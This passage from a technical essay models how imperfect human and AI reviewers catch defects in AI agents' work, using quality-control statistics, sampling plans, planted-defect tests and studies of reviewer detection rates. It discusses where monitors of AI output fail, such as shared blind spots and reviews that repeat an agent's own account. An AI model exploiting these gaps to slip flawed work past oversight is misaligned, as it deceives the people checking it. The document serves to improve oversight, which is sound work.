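*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*,

which is 2.6% here. More than three-quarters of the flags are false, even though the reviewer is right about 98% of sound summaries, because there are 99 sound summaries for every defective one. A team that took the flags at face value would think the agent was two and a half times as bad as it is.

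If the team knows *d* and *a*, it can solve the equation for the true error rate:

*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*).

For the insurer this is (0.0258 − 0.02)/0.58, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen introduced the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the raw share of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, using human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge is right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method fails if *d* equals *a*, because the reviewer then flags sound and defective work equally often.

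When defects are rare, a small error in *a* can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If *a* is really 2.5% and the team assumes 2%, it will estimate an error rate of 1.9% instead of the true 1%. Measuring *a* to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 summaries that the team already knows are sound. Even if the insurer knows *d* and *a* exactly, it needs about 7.5 times as many reviews to estimate *p* as precisely as it could with a perfect reviewer.

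Comparing two agents is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same *d* and *a* for both can create a false difference, because a judge may treat one model's work differently from another's. Suppose a new agent's true error rate is also 1%, but its unfamiliar style makes the reviewer flag 3% of its correct summaries. Correcting with the old *d* and *a* would put its error rate at 2.7%.

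It is usually easier to have a second person check each flag. That removes the false alarms, so the team only has to divide the share of confirmed defects by *d*. The second person should examine the specific fault the reviewer reported, because a fresh six-minute review would miss 40% of the real defects and clear them for release.

### A higher break-even rate

Reviewing an output now prevents an expected loss of *pdL* instead of *pL*. It also adds the occasional cost of rejecting sound work, such as the time someone spends rewriting a correct summary or arguing that it was right. If each false rejection costs *C*, review pays when

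*pdL* > *k* + (1 − *p*)*aC*.

The break-even error rate is therefore (*k* + *aC*)/(*dL* + *aC*). With *k* = 6, *L* = 600 and *C* = 30, it is about 1.8%, compared with 1% for a perfect reviewer. Missed defects alone would raise it to 1.7%. If a false rejection led to 300 minutes of rewriting instead of 30, the break-even rate would be 3.3%.

The same costs appear in other kinds of inspection. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (2015) adds up the costs of clearing dangerous containers, rejecting harmless ones and running the sensors.

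At an error rate of 2%, reviewing all 200 summaries would save the insurer 20 hours a day with a perfect reviewer, but only about two hours with this one.

### Fewer reviews or more?

When reviews miss more defects, each one is less valuable, which is a reason to review less. But it then takes more reviews to reach a given quality. The first effect matters if the insurer wants to minimise cost, and the second if it has promised its clients a certain standard.

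Suppose the agent's error rate is 1.5%. On cost alone, the insurer should review everything with a perfect reviewer and nothing with the weaker one, because 1.5% lies between the two break-even rates. But suppose it has promised that no more than 1% of summaries will be wrong on average. If it reviews a share *s* and corrects what the reviewer finds, the share still defective is

*p*(1 − *sd*).

A perfect reviewer would have to read 67 of the day's 200 summaries to meet the promise, and the weaker one would have to read 111. Even if the weaker reviewer read all 200, *p*(1 − *d*), or 0.6%, would still be defective. If the insurer had promised 0.5%, reviewing every summary once would not be enough, and it would need a better reviewer, a second review or a better agent.

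### What happens to a sampling plan for lots

In the 1970s, quality engineers worked out how missed defects and false alarms affect sampling plans. Collins and colleagues calculated in 1973 how inspection errors change the chance of accepting a lot, the quality of released goods and the total amount of inspection, according to Duffuaa and Khan's *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures* (2005). Bennett, Case and Schmidt looked for the cheapest plan when inspectors make both kinds of error in *The economic effects of inspector error on attribute sampling plans* (1974). The dissertation *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974) also calculated the extra cost of using a plan designed for perfect inspectors.

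A simple way to find the new acceptance curve is to put the flagged share *q* in place of *p* in the binomial formula. The insurer's plan checks 50 summaries and accepts the lot if the reviewer flags at most one:

| Error rate | Perfect reviewer accepts | Reviewer misses 40% | Reviewer also flags 2% of sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 99% | 68% |
| 1% | 91% | 96% | 63% |
| 2% | 74% | 88% | 53% |
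| 5% | 28% | 56% | 29% |
| 8% | 8% | 30% | 15% |

Missed defects make the plan too lenient at every agent error rate, while false alarms make it stricter. With both, the chance of accepting a lot depends much less on the agent's error rate, so the plan is worse at telling good lots from bad. The two effects nearly cancel out at a 5% error rate, which could easily mislead a team that tested its plan only on bad lots. Even if the agent never made a mistake, false alarms would cause the plan to reject 26% of its lots.

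The insurer could redesign the plan to restore the original protection, but the reviewer would have to check about 200 summaries, which is the insurer's whole lot, and accept the lot if there were no more than eight flags. It is clearly better to have someone reliably check whether each flag is a real defect. The reviewer could then check 83 summaries and accept the lot if there were no more than one confirmed defect, which gives nearly the same protection as the original plan with a perfect reviewer. For a good agent, only about two flags per lot would need this second check.

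Neither change restores the average outgoing quality limit. That limit exists because a perfect reviewer who reads a rejected lot removes every defect in it. This reviewer misses 40% of them, so the share of defects after review keeps rising as the agent gets worse. With the original sample of 50, that share is 2.7% at an error rate of 5% and 3.7% at 8%, compared with a limit of about 1.25% for a perfect reviewer.

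### Continuous plans and long runs

Under Dodge's continuous plan, CSP-1, any flag sends the reviewer back to full review, but only a real find removes a defect. The flagged share *q* therefore replaces *p* in the formula for the share reviewed, *F*, and the share of defects left is *p*(1 − *dF*). Case, Bennett and Schmidt published an analysis of CSP-1 with inspection errors in 1973. For the insurer's version, with 50 clean reviews and then one summary in ten, the results are:

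| Error rate | Reviewed, perfect reviewer | Reviewed, with errors | Defects left, perfect reviewer | Defects left, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 29% | 0.84% | 0.83% |
| 4% | 46% | 50% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 96% | 87% | 0.4% | 4.8% |

At 1%, false alarms nearly double the amount of review, and the extra review happens to make up for the missed defects, so the insurer gets the same quality. At 10%, most of the work still goes to review, but the reviewer misses so many defects that about 11 times as many get through.

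In *A mixed inspection policy for csp-t and precise inspection under inspection errors*, 于, 游 and 吳 (2012) add a second, precise inspection to CSP-T, a continuous sampling plan that lowers the sampling fraction in steps. They calculate what shares of the uninspected, passed and flagged items should get the precise inspection to maximize profit per item. A team could similarly divide an expert's time among unread, passed and flagged outputs.

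In a long run, a fault that the reviewer misses at one checkpoint survives at least until the next, and the agent continues to build on it. If each check independently has a probability *d* of finding the fault, the average amount of work to redo rises from *T*/2 steps to *T*(1/*d* − 1/2). The best interval is then

*T* = √(*k*/[*pr*(1/*d* − 1/2)]).

In the earlier example with 2-minute checks and 1% of steps going wrong, the best interval falls from 20 steps to 13 when *d* is 0.6. False alarms lengthen the interval because they add to the average time each check takes. If 2% of checks on sound work waste 30 minutes each, the interval rises to about 15 steps. Missed faults call for more frequent checks of work in progress because a later check can still find a fault that an earlier one missed. For finished outputs, missed faults instead raise the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile.

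### When a second review is worthwhile

If two reviewers each find 60% of defects and their misses are independent, both miss a defect 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. The second reviewer adds only 24 percentage points because the first has already found most of the defects. If either reviewer can reject a summary, the pair also wrongly rejects about 4% of sound ones.

The insurer should compare the error rate after the first review with the break-even rate. Among summaries that pass, the share still defective is

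*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

If the agent's initial error rate is 2%, the rate after one review is 0.8%. This is well below the break-even rate of 1.8%, so a second review would cost more than it saved. The first review is worthwhile if the agent's initial error rate is above 1.8%, the second if it is above 4.4%, and the third if it is above 10%. Duffuaa and Khan apply the same reasoning to critical parts, such as aircraft parts. Each part that passes inspection goes through another round, and the best number of rounds minimizes the total cost of inspections, false rejections and missed defects per accepted part.

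Reading an unread summary is better than rereading a similar one that has already been checked. At an error rate of 2%, reading 100 summaries once finds 1.2 defects on average, while reading 50 of them twice finds 0.84. A second review is better only if the expected loss *pL* for the checked summary is at least about two and a half times that for the unread one, which is often true when the loss from a missed defect varies between summaries. The insurer's earlier figures were 2,600 minutes lost per missed defect for disputed claims and 100 for routine ones. If both have an error rate of 2%, a second review of a disputed claim saves about 13 minutes on average, compared with 1.2 for a first review of a routine claim.

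When several reviewers check the same work, the effect of their errors depends on how their votes are combined. In *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) modeled five fictitious inspectors of varying skill checking the same three garments from a lot of 15. With a majority vote, the acceptance curve stayed close to the one for perfect inspection even at moderate error rates. When a garment passed only if all five approved it, the plan became far too strict, because at the moderate error rates assumed in the paper, at least one inspector would object to a sound garment 66% of the time.

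A majority vote barely reduces missed defects if each reviewer finds only slightly more than half of all defects. If three of the insurer's reviewers voted this way, they would catch 65% of defects, barely more than one reviewer would, though they would wrongly reject only 0.1% of sound summaries. If each reviewer found only 40% of defects, the vote would catch 35%, less than one reviewer would. A team that worries mainly about missed defects should let any reviewer send work back, then have someone confirm the flags.

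### Shared blind spots

The 84% figure depends on the two reviewers missing different defects. Maisano and colleagues assume this in their model but warn that inspectors who never talk to each other can still tend to misjudge the same kind of flaw.

Suppose 30% of the defects in claim summaries involve a policy clause that neither reviewer knows about, and each reviewer finds 86% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 69%. A second review is then worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above about 12%, instead of 4.4%.

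In general, if the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a defect is

(1 − *d*)² + ρ*d*(1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the pair catches 72%. With ρ = 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. Two runs of the same AI checker with the same instructions are probably highly correlated, as are two people who use the same checklist. It is better to pair reviewers who work in different ways, such as a program that recalculates the payments and a person who compares the wording with the policy. The second check may be worthwhile even if it finds fewer defects overall, if it finds those the first tends to miss.

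### Measuring misses with planted defects

A review record shows which defects the reviewer found but not how many they missed. A team can estimate this by planting known defects in sound outputs, mixing those outputs with the ordinary work and counting how many of the planted defects the reviewer catches. The team has to keep a list of the planted defects so that it can remove any the reviewer missed before release.

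Suppose the insurer plants 50 defects and the reviewer finds 30, which gives an estimate of 60% for *d*. If the reviewer also finds 18 natural defects in the same period, the estimated total is 18/0.6 = 30, so about 12 were missed. With only 50 planted defects, the estimate of *d* is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The number of natural defects could therefore be from about 24 to 39, and allowing for chance in the 18 finds would widen that range.

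The main bias is that planted defects are often easier to find than natural ones. A transposed digit is simple to insert and fairly simple to spot, while a natural mistake may be a plausible misreading of the policy. If the reviewer finds only 40% of natural defects, the 18 finds imply 45 defects, of which 27 escaped instead of 12. Reusing real defects that customers reported makes the test more realistic but biases the result the other way, since a reviewer has already missed many of them.

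A team should also measure *d* under ordinary conditions. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978) points out that inspectors' error rates change with the quality of the incoming work, its complexity and the type of fault. A test in which one in ten summaries contains a planted error may therefore give a poor estimate of *d* for a normal day, when one in a hundred contains an error.

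### Estimating misses from the overlap between two reviewers

The second method, capture–recapture, needs no planted defects. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking the fish they catch, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Here, two reviewers separately read the same outputs, and the team counts how many defects both found.

Suppose each finds 30 defects in 1,000 summaries, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, which suggests a detection probability of 60%. If the 30 defects that the second reviewer found are 60% of the total, there are 50 altogether:

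total defects ≈ 30 × 30/18 = 50.

Together the reviewers found 42 different defects out of an estimated 50, so about eight remain. The estimate could easily be off by nine in either direction through chance alone.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If 15 of the 50 defects involve the clause that neither reviewer knows about, each reviewer still finds 30, but they have about 26 in common. The formula then gives a total of 35, which is the number of defects they could see. Each reviewer appears to catch 86% of defects instead of 60%, and the team thinks one defect has escaped when about 16 have. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on dates, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

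False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers rarely flag the same sound summary. If each wrongly flags 2% of the sound summaries in this example and nobody checks the flags, the formula gives about 130 defects instead of 50. The team should therefore confirm the flags before counting, which takes much less work than confirming whether all 1,000 summaries are sound. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* deals with the same situation in medicine, where doctors give patients two screening tests and confirm the diagnosis only for those with a positive result.

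Planted defects can reveal a blind spot that the overlap can't, but only if someone thinks to plant that kind of defect. Customer complaints and later audits can suggest what to plant, since they turn up defects that both reviewers missed. If customers keep complaining about a clause that reviewers never flag, the insurer should plant errors involving that clause and see whether anyone finds them.

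## How many defects do reviewers actually catch in AI work?

The insurer's reviewer, who finds 60% of defects, is a made-up example. Detection rates measured in experiments range from almost zero to over 90%, depending on the reviewer, the kind of defect and how the reviewer checks.

### What factories learned about inspectors

Industrial researchers have studied human inspectors since the early 20th century, and their most consistent finding is that inspectors make mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* gives an error rate of about one in a thousand for the simplest accept-or-reject decisions. Most real inspection is more complex and has a typical error rate of 20% to 30%. That range comes from a 1975 source and includes both missed defects and false alarms. Misses are much more common, so the range suggests that inspectors catch very roughly 70% to 80% of defects.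 Inspectors found only about half of the defects in liquid penetrant testing, where they look for dye that has seeped into surface cracks.

An inspector first searches for anything suspicious, then decides whether it is a defect. The search is more likely to fail than the decision. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. They should not work for more than two hours without a break.

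Good inspectors are also hard to pick in advance. Ann Speed, one of the paper's authors, and her team tested more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners. The screeners' accuracy varied a great deal, but no set of aptitude tests or personal characteristics explained more than 4% of the variation. A team that reviews agents' work will probably gain more from training, clear procedures and good tools than from looking for people who are naturally good at spotting mistakes.

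### Programmers who were confident and wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit and run it, and question the agent, before handing the code over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed those checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

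Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most of the failures happened even though the participant did some extra checking:

| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

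They fixed the other two defects less directly. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Many participants never thought of such a test, and in five cases participants ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result.

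Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. How thoroughly they said they had checked, compared with their own usual rating, was a better warning sign. Among the 16 people who fixed only one of the two silent defects, the thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have been spent on the repair.

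More skilled programmers also fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their first solutions had done. They targeted their checks better in the last three tasks but didn't check more often. This suggests that telling reviewers what they missed may help, although practice alone may explain part of the improvement.

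Professional reviewers who will have to maintain the code may well do better than 39%. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more.

### A clearer display of the agent's work

If reviewers miss defects because an agent's record is long and tedious, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and lists every step it takes.

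In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. But the flowchart's low score is plausible, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without showing mistakes inside the steps.

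For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the agent's record. Participants were 73% accurate overall with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

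People seemed to find errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though with so few people this is also uncertain. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 under the old display. One likely reason is that the new display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. A summary like this saves time, but it repeats the agent's account of its work, which the reviewer is supposed to be checking.

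### Less effort when the AI seems sure

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put less effort into judging a statement when the AI's probability that it was true was close to 0 or 1. In their online experiment, participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true after seeing a probability from GPT-4o, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The researchers measured effort by time taken, clicks on a search link and reported use of outside sources.

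The lower effort isn't necessarily a mistake. In the search model, the best review is also shorter when an error is less likely, and putting in less effort made people's own judgements only slightly less precise. Trusting their own information too much was a bigger problem. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

However, participants had an accurate probability to guide them. An agent's summary usually doesn't include one, so a reviewer who checks less carefully because the text is fluent has no comparable reason for doing so.

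### People miss more defects when defects are rare

Psychologists have also found a prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when there are fewer of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered images. The first two columns below give their results, and the others show what the same miss rates would mean for defects in an agent's work.

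| Share of images with a target | Targets missed | Share of outputs with a missed defect | The same, if people always missed 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many of the misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, a reply by Wolfe and colleagues the same year, found that the effect persisted in a series of experiments. It concluded that rarity makes people less willing to report a target rather than less able to see one. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback helped.

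The evidence from radiology is also mixed. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), Gur and colleagues found no significant change in readers' accuracy as the share of abnormal cases varied between 2% and 28%. But in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's regular workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases had cancer. The second result is more relevant to a review team because it comes from experts doing their normal job.

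These experiments used images, and the effect may be smaller when reviewers check a claim summary against a file, which is slower and more deliberate. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect in agent work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and over the whole experiment participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

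If the effect carries over, the detection probability *d* depends on the error rate *p*, while the basic models treat it as fixed. With the miss rates in the table, an agent whose error rate fell from 10% to 1% would cut escapes by a factor of about five instead of ten. The break-even error rate would also rise as *d* falls. With a 6-minute review and 600 minutes lost per escape, it is about 1.1% for a reviewer who finds 93% of defects and about 1.4% for one who finds 70%.

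The effect can also make a test of the reviewer misleading. Suppose the insurer tests the reviewer on summaries of which half are defective, and measures *d* as 93%. The reviewer then finds seven of the ten defects in a thousand real summaries. The insurer divides seven by 0.93 and concludes that about half a defect escaped, when three did. The detection rates in the experiments with agents could be too high for the same reason, since at least half of the outputs in Dissanayake's study and in the second and third Microsoft studies were wrong.

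See and colleagues describe human detection of defects as ineffective in factories where only about one item in a million is defective. Engineers there look instead for signs that the process has shifted.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer that starts every review afresh doesn't remember how rare defects have been. Lijo's experiment showed that it can still neglect its checks if someone tells it defects are rare. It also has weaknesses of its own.

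Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, tested AI inspectors on real rather than planted defects in AI agents' work. Their system writes difficult finance and law questions, each with a full worked answer. Normally, a second agent checks the answer by deriving it again from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's conclusions, and a third agent compares the two. The researchers took 133 defects exposed this way and tested whether inspectors would have found them by reading the answer alongside the evidence. Two inspectors read each answer in turn, and the second also saw the first one's report.

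Together the inspectors found 76 of the 133 defects (57%). For another 15 (11%), they questioned the right item but misdescribed the problem, and they missed the other 42 (32%). They found most numerical errors and most cases of missing evidence. They did worst when an answer was internally consistent but went beyond the evidence, or when the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. Most of the missed defects were serious, since 29 of the 42 required a change to the main conclusion.

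Working the answer out again is therefore a better check than reading it when a wrong answer can look right. The 57% doesn't measure how much better, because the test included only defects that the second derivation had already caught. There may be other defects that only a careful reader would have found.

In a smaller test of newer models, Chen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra review 50 finished finance questions in which human experts had found five problems. Both models found all five, but with so few problems, this result is compatible with a true detection probability as low as about 55%. The models also raised nine and seven false alarms, respectively, among the other 45 questions, so an expert would have to check their flags. Experts also missed problems. Of the two who reviewed a larger set of 186 questions, one flagged 14 and the other five. A re-examination confirmed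 12 problems, so the second expert had missed at least seven.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed figures on AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. The errors were of four types and three levels of severity. For example, a subtle numerical error was a small mismatch between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100%. The table gives average detection rates, excluding two small models that found almost nothing.

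| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

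The type of error affected detection more than its severity did. In astrophysics, reviewers usually missed even blatant misuse of a citation, because they had to open the cited paper to see it. Reviewers caught a smaller share of the "clear" general errors than of the subtle ones because the subtle ones included typos, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones included inconsistencies between methods and results.

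The best reviewers did much better than these averages. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found 71% of all errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% and 81%. These models date from the first half of 2026, so current ones probably find more.

Claude Code, the coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee's report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check. With the short request, it wrote no checking scripts, although it had the tools to do so. Even with the detailed instructions, it never looked up a cited paper. Skepthical, which is required to look up cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other eleven systems found more than 27%. A team that wants an AI reviewer to consult sources should make that a required step.

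Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a similar effect with two older open-weight models. The models detected 12% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of their reviews of text-only papers described figures the models had never received.

False alarms were less of a problem in Zubeldia's benchmark, except in mathematics. For most systems, judges rejected fewer than 10% of the flags raised on papers without planted errors, but they rejected 30% of the mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of flags, not of sound outputs, so they can't be used as the false alarm probability *a*.

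Most of the judges were AI models too. One of the researchers checked 132 of their verdicts on whether a reviewer had caught a defect, all from one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the AI judges said the reviewer had caught the defect and the researcher disagreed, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

An AI reviewer can be worth using even if it misses many defects, because each review costs so little. A review by a single model took one or two minutes and cost about 50 cents. If it finds 60% of defects and each defect that gets through costs $500, the review breaks even when about 0.17% of the items reviewed are defective, before counting the time people spend on false alarms.

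### Do AI reviewers share the agent's blind spots?

A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may misunderstand a document in the same way. The available measurements of this are indirect.

Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the correlation between the errors different reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. It ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. For Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions, it was 0.27. At that correlation, the two together would find about 83% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone and 89% if their misses were independent. For errors in citations and numbers, their finds were almost independent.

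However, this overlap is between two reviewers, not between a reviewer and the agent whose work it checks. An AI model planted the errors deliberately rather than making them by mistake.

The VADE test is closer, because the inspectors used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had done most of the original work. They missed 32% of its defects. But the agents that derived the answers again exposed all of these defects, and they also ran mainly on that model. So the model could often reach a better answer, and seeing the existing one seems to have made the fault harder to notice. Chen and colleagues didn't try an inspector from another model family, so the test doesn't show whether one would have missed fewer.

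The 133 defects would not include any that both the original agent and the second agent made, unless the third agent noticed them. Some such defects certainly exist. In one case, both agents used the same sources, a narrower range than the question allowed, so they agreed with each other and missed that the wider range supported a different answer. A reviewer should therefore be able to look beyond the evidence the agent chose.

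### From planted defects to natural ones

Planted defects are good for comparing reviewers, since every reviewer faces the same defects and the team knows the right answers. They are much less reliable for estimating how many natural defects a reviewer catches, because that depends on the mix of defect types, which may differ between planted and natural defects.

In Dissanayake's experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, a difference the researchers had not anticipated from their pilot. If the insurer plants equal numbers of two kinds of defect with these detection rates, it will measure a detection probability of about 42%. But if nine out of ten natural defects are of the harder kind, the true probability is only about 15%.

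Zubeldia and colleagues measured part of this effect. Three AI models with detailed instructions found 17% of planted citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. The machine-learning set contained more errors that a reader who knew the field could spot without opening the cited paper. If it had contained the same mix of errors as the astrophysics set, the models would have found about 40% of them.

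Natural defects that have already been found, like the 133 in VADE, avoid the problem of artificial faults but exclude defects nobody has noticed. A team can use both natural and planted defects, calculate *d* separately for each type of defect, and weight the results by how often each type appears in complaints and later audits. Those weights will be rough, but they are better than letting whoever planted the defects decide the mix.

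## Should reviews be random or aimed at risky outputs?

Most of the sampling plans described so far give every output in a lot the same chance of review. Financial auditors often give some transactions a higher chance, because a mistake in a $50,000 payment matters far more than one in a $50 payment, and some kinds of transaction go wrong more often than others. Suppose the insurer's agent also prepares 1,000 claim payments a month, worth $1,000,000 in total, and the insurer can tolerate up to $50,000 of errors.

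The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Under its audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the auditor examines every item too important to leave to chance, such as one that could exceed the tolerable amount of error on its own, and samples from the rest.

### Drawing dollars instead of payments

In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars at random and reviews the whole payment that contains each one. A $10,000 payment is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 payment. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, explains that this directs effort to the larger items and can reduce the sample size.

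If wrong payments account for $50,000 of the million, each draw has a 5% chance of landing on one. The chance that 60 draws all miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if 60 draws turn up no errors, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that less than $50,000 is wrong. This is the zero-failure rule applied to dollars instead of outputs. The PCAOB uses the same figures for testing a company's controls. If the auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate, 60 items with no failures may be enough evidence, but two or more failures may be too many.

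Sampling by dollar, which makes larger payments more likely to be selected, helps most when the errors are in large payments. Suppose four wrong payments of $12,500 account for all $50,000 in errors. A sample of 60 payments, each equally likely to be selected, would miss all four 78% of the time.

If the insurer could tolerate only $10,000 of errors, it would need 299 clean draws, the same number as for a 1% error rate. A single error also changes the conclusion. If one of the 60 draws is an entirely wrong payment, the best estimate of the total error is about $17,000, but at 95% confidence it could be as high as $77,000.

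The method is much weaker at finding payments that are too small. If the agent pays $100 on a claim worth $10,000, the payment is only as likely to be selected as any other $100 payment. If it pays nothing, there is no payment to select. The PCAOB tells auditors to look for omissions in a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. Similarly, the insurer would need to sample incoming claims.

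If the reviewer finds only 60% of errors, the insurer needs 99 clean draws instead of 60.

### When other checks share the work

The sample doesn't have to provide all the assurance. In the audit risk model, a serious error remains at the end only if it occurs and every safeguard misses it:

- Inherent risk is the chance that errors above the tolerable amount occur in the first place, before any controls.
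- Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own controls fail to prevent or catch them.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's checks then miss them too.

The PCAOB divides detection risk between the sample and the auditor's other checks, such as comparing totals with those of earlier months. The overall audit risk is the product of all these risks. The acceptable risk for the sample is therefore

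sample risk = audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other checks miss the errors).

Suppose the insurer wants an audit risk of 5% and assumes that serious errors will occur, so inherent risk is 100%. Its automatic tests miss half of these errors, and an AI checker misses 30% of those that remain. The sample can then have a 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, risk of missing the rest, so the insurer needs 22 clean draws instead of 60.

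The 30% has to refer to errors that the automatic tests have already missed, which may be harder to catch than average. If the AI checker misses 80% of those, the insurer needs 41 clean draws. Auditors usually estimate these risks by judgement, and the PCAOB warns that the model doesn't include every relevant factor. A team that overestimates how well each safeguard works can easily justify a very small sample.

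### Dividing reviews between groups

Auditors also divide items into groups, or strata, and sample each group separately. If the items within each group are similar, a smaller total sample gives the same precision. IAASA adds that results from one group apply only to that group, so the auditor must estimate the errors in each group before adding them up.

To measure the overall error rate with the fewest reviews, a team should give each group a share of the reviews in proportion to

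*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the number of outputs in the group and *p* is its error rate. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The square root is the standard deviation, which is larger when the outcome of a review is less predictable. If reviews take longer in some groups, the team also divides by the square root of the review time.

Suppose the insurer has 400 reviews to divide among a month's 4,000 claim summaries:

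| | Routine claims | Disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3,200 | 800 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 8% |
| Reviews in proportion to group size | 320 | 80 |
| Reviews under Neyman allocation | 204 | 196 |

With Neyman allocation, 250 reviews measure the overall error rate as precisely as 400 drawn at random from all the summaries. The insurer needs only a rough idea of the two error rates beforehand.

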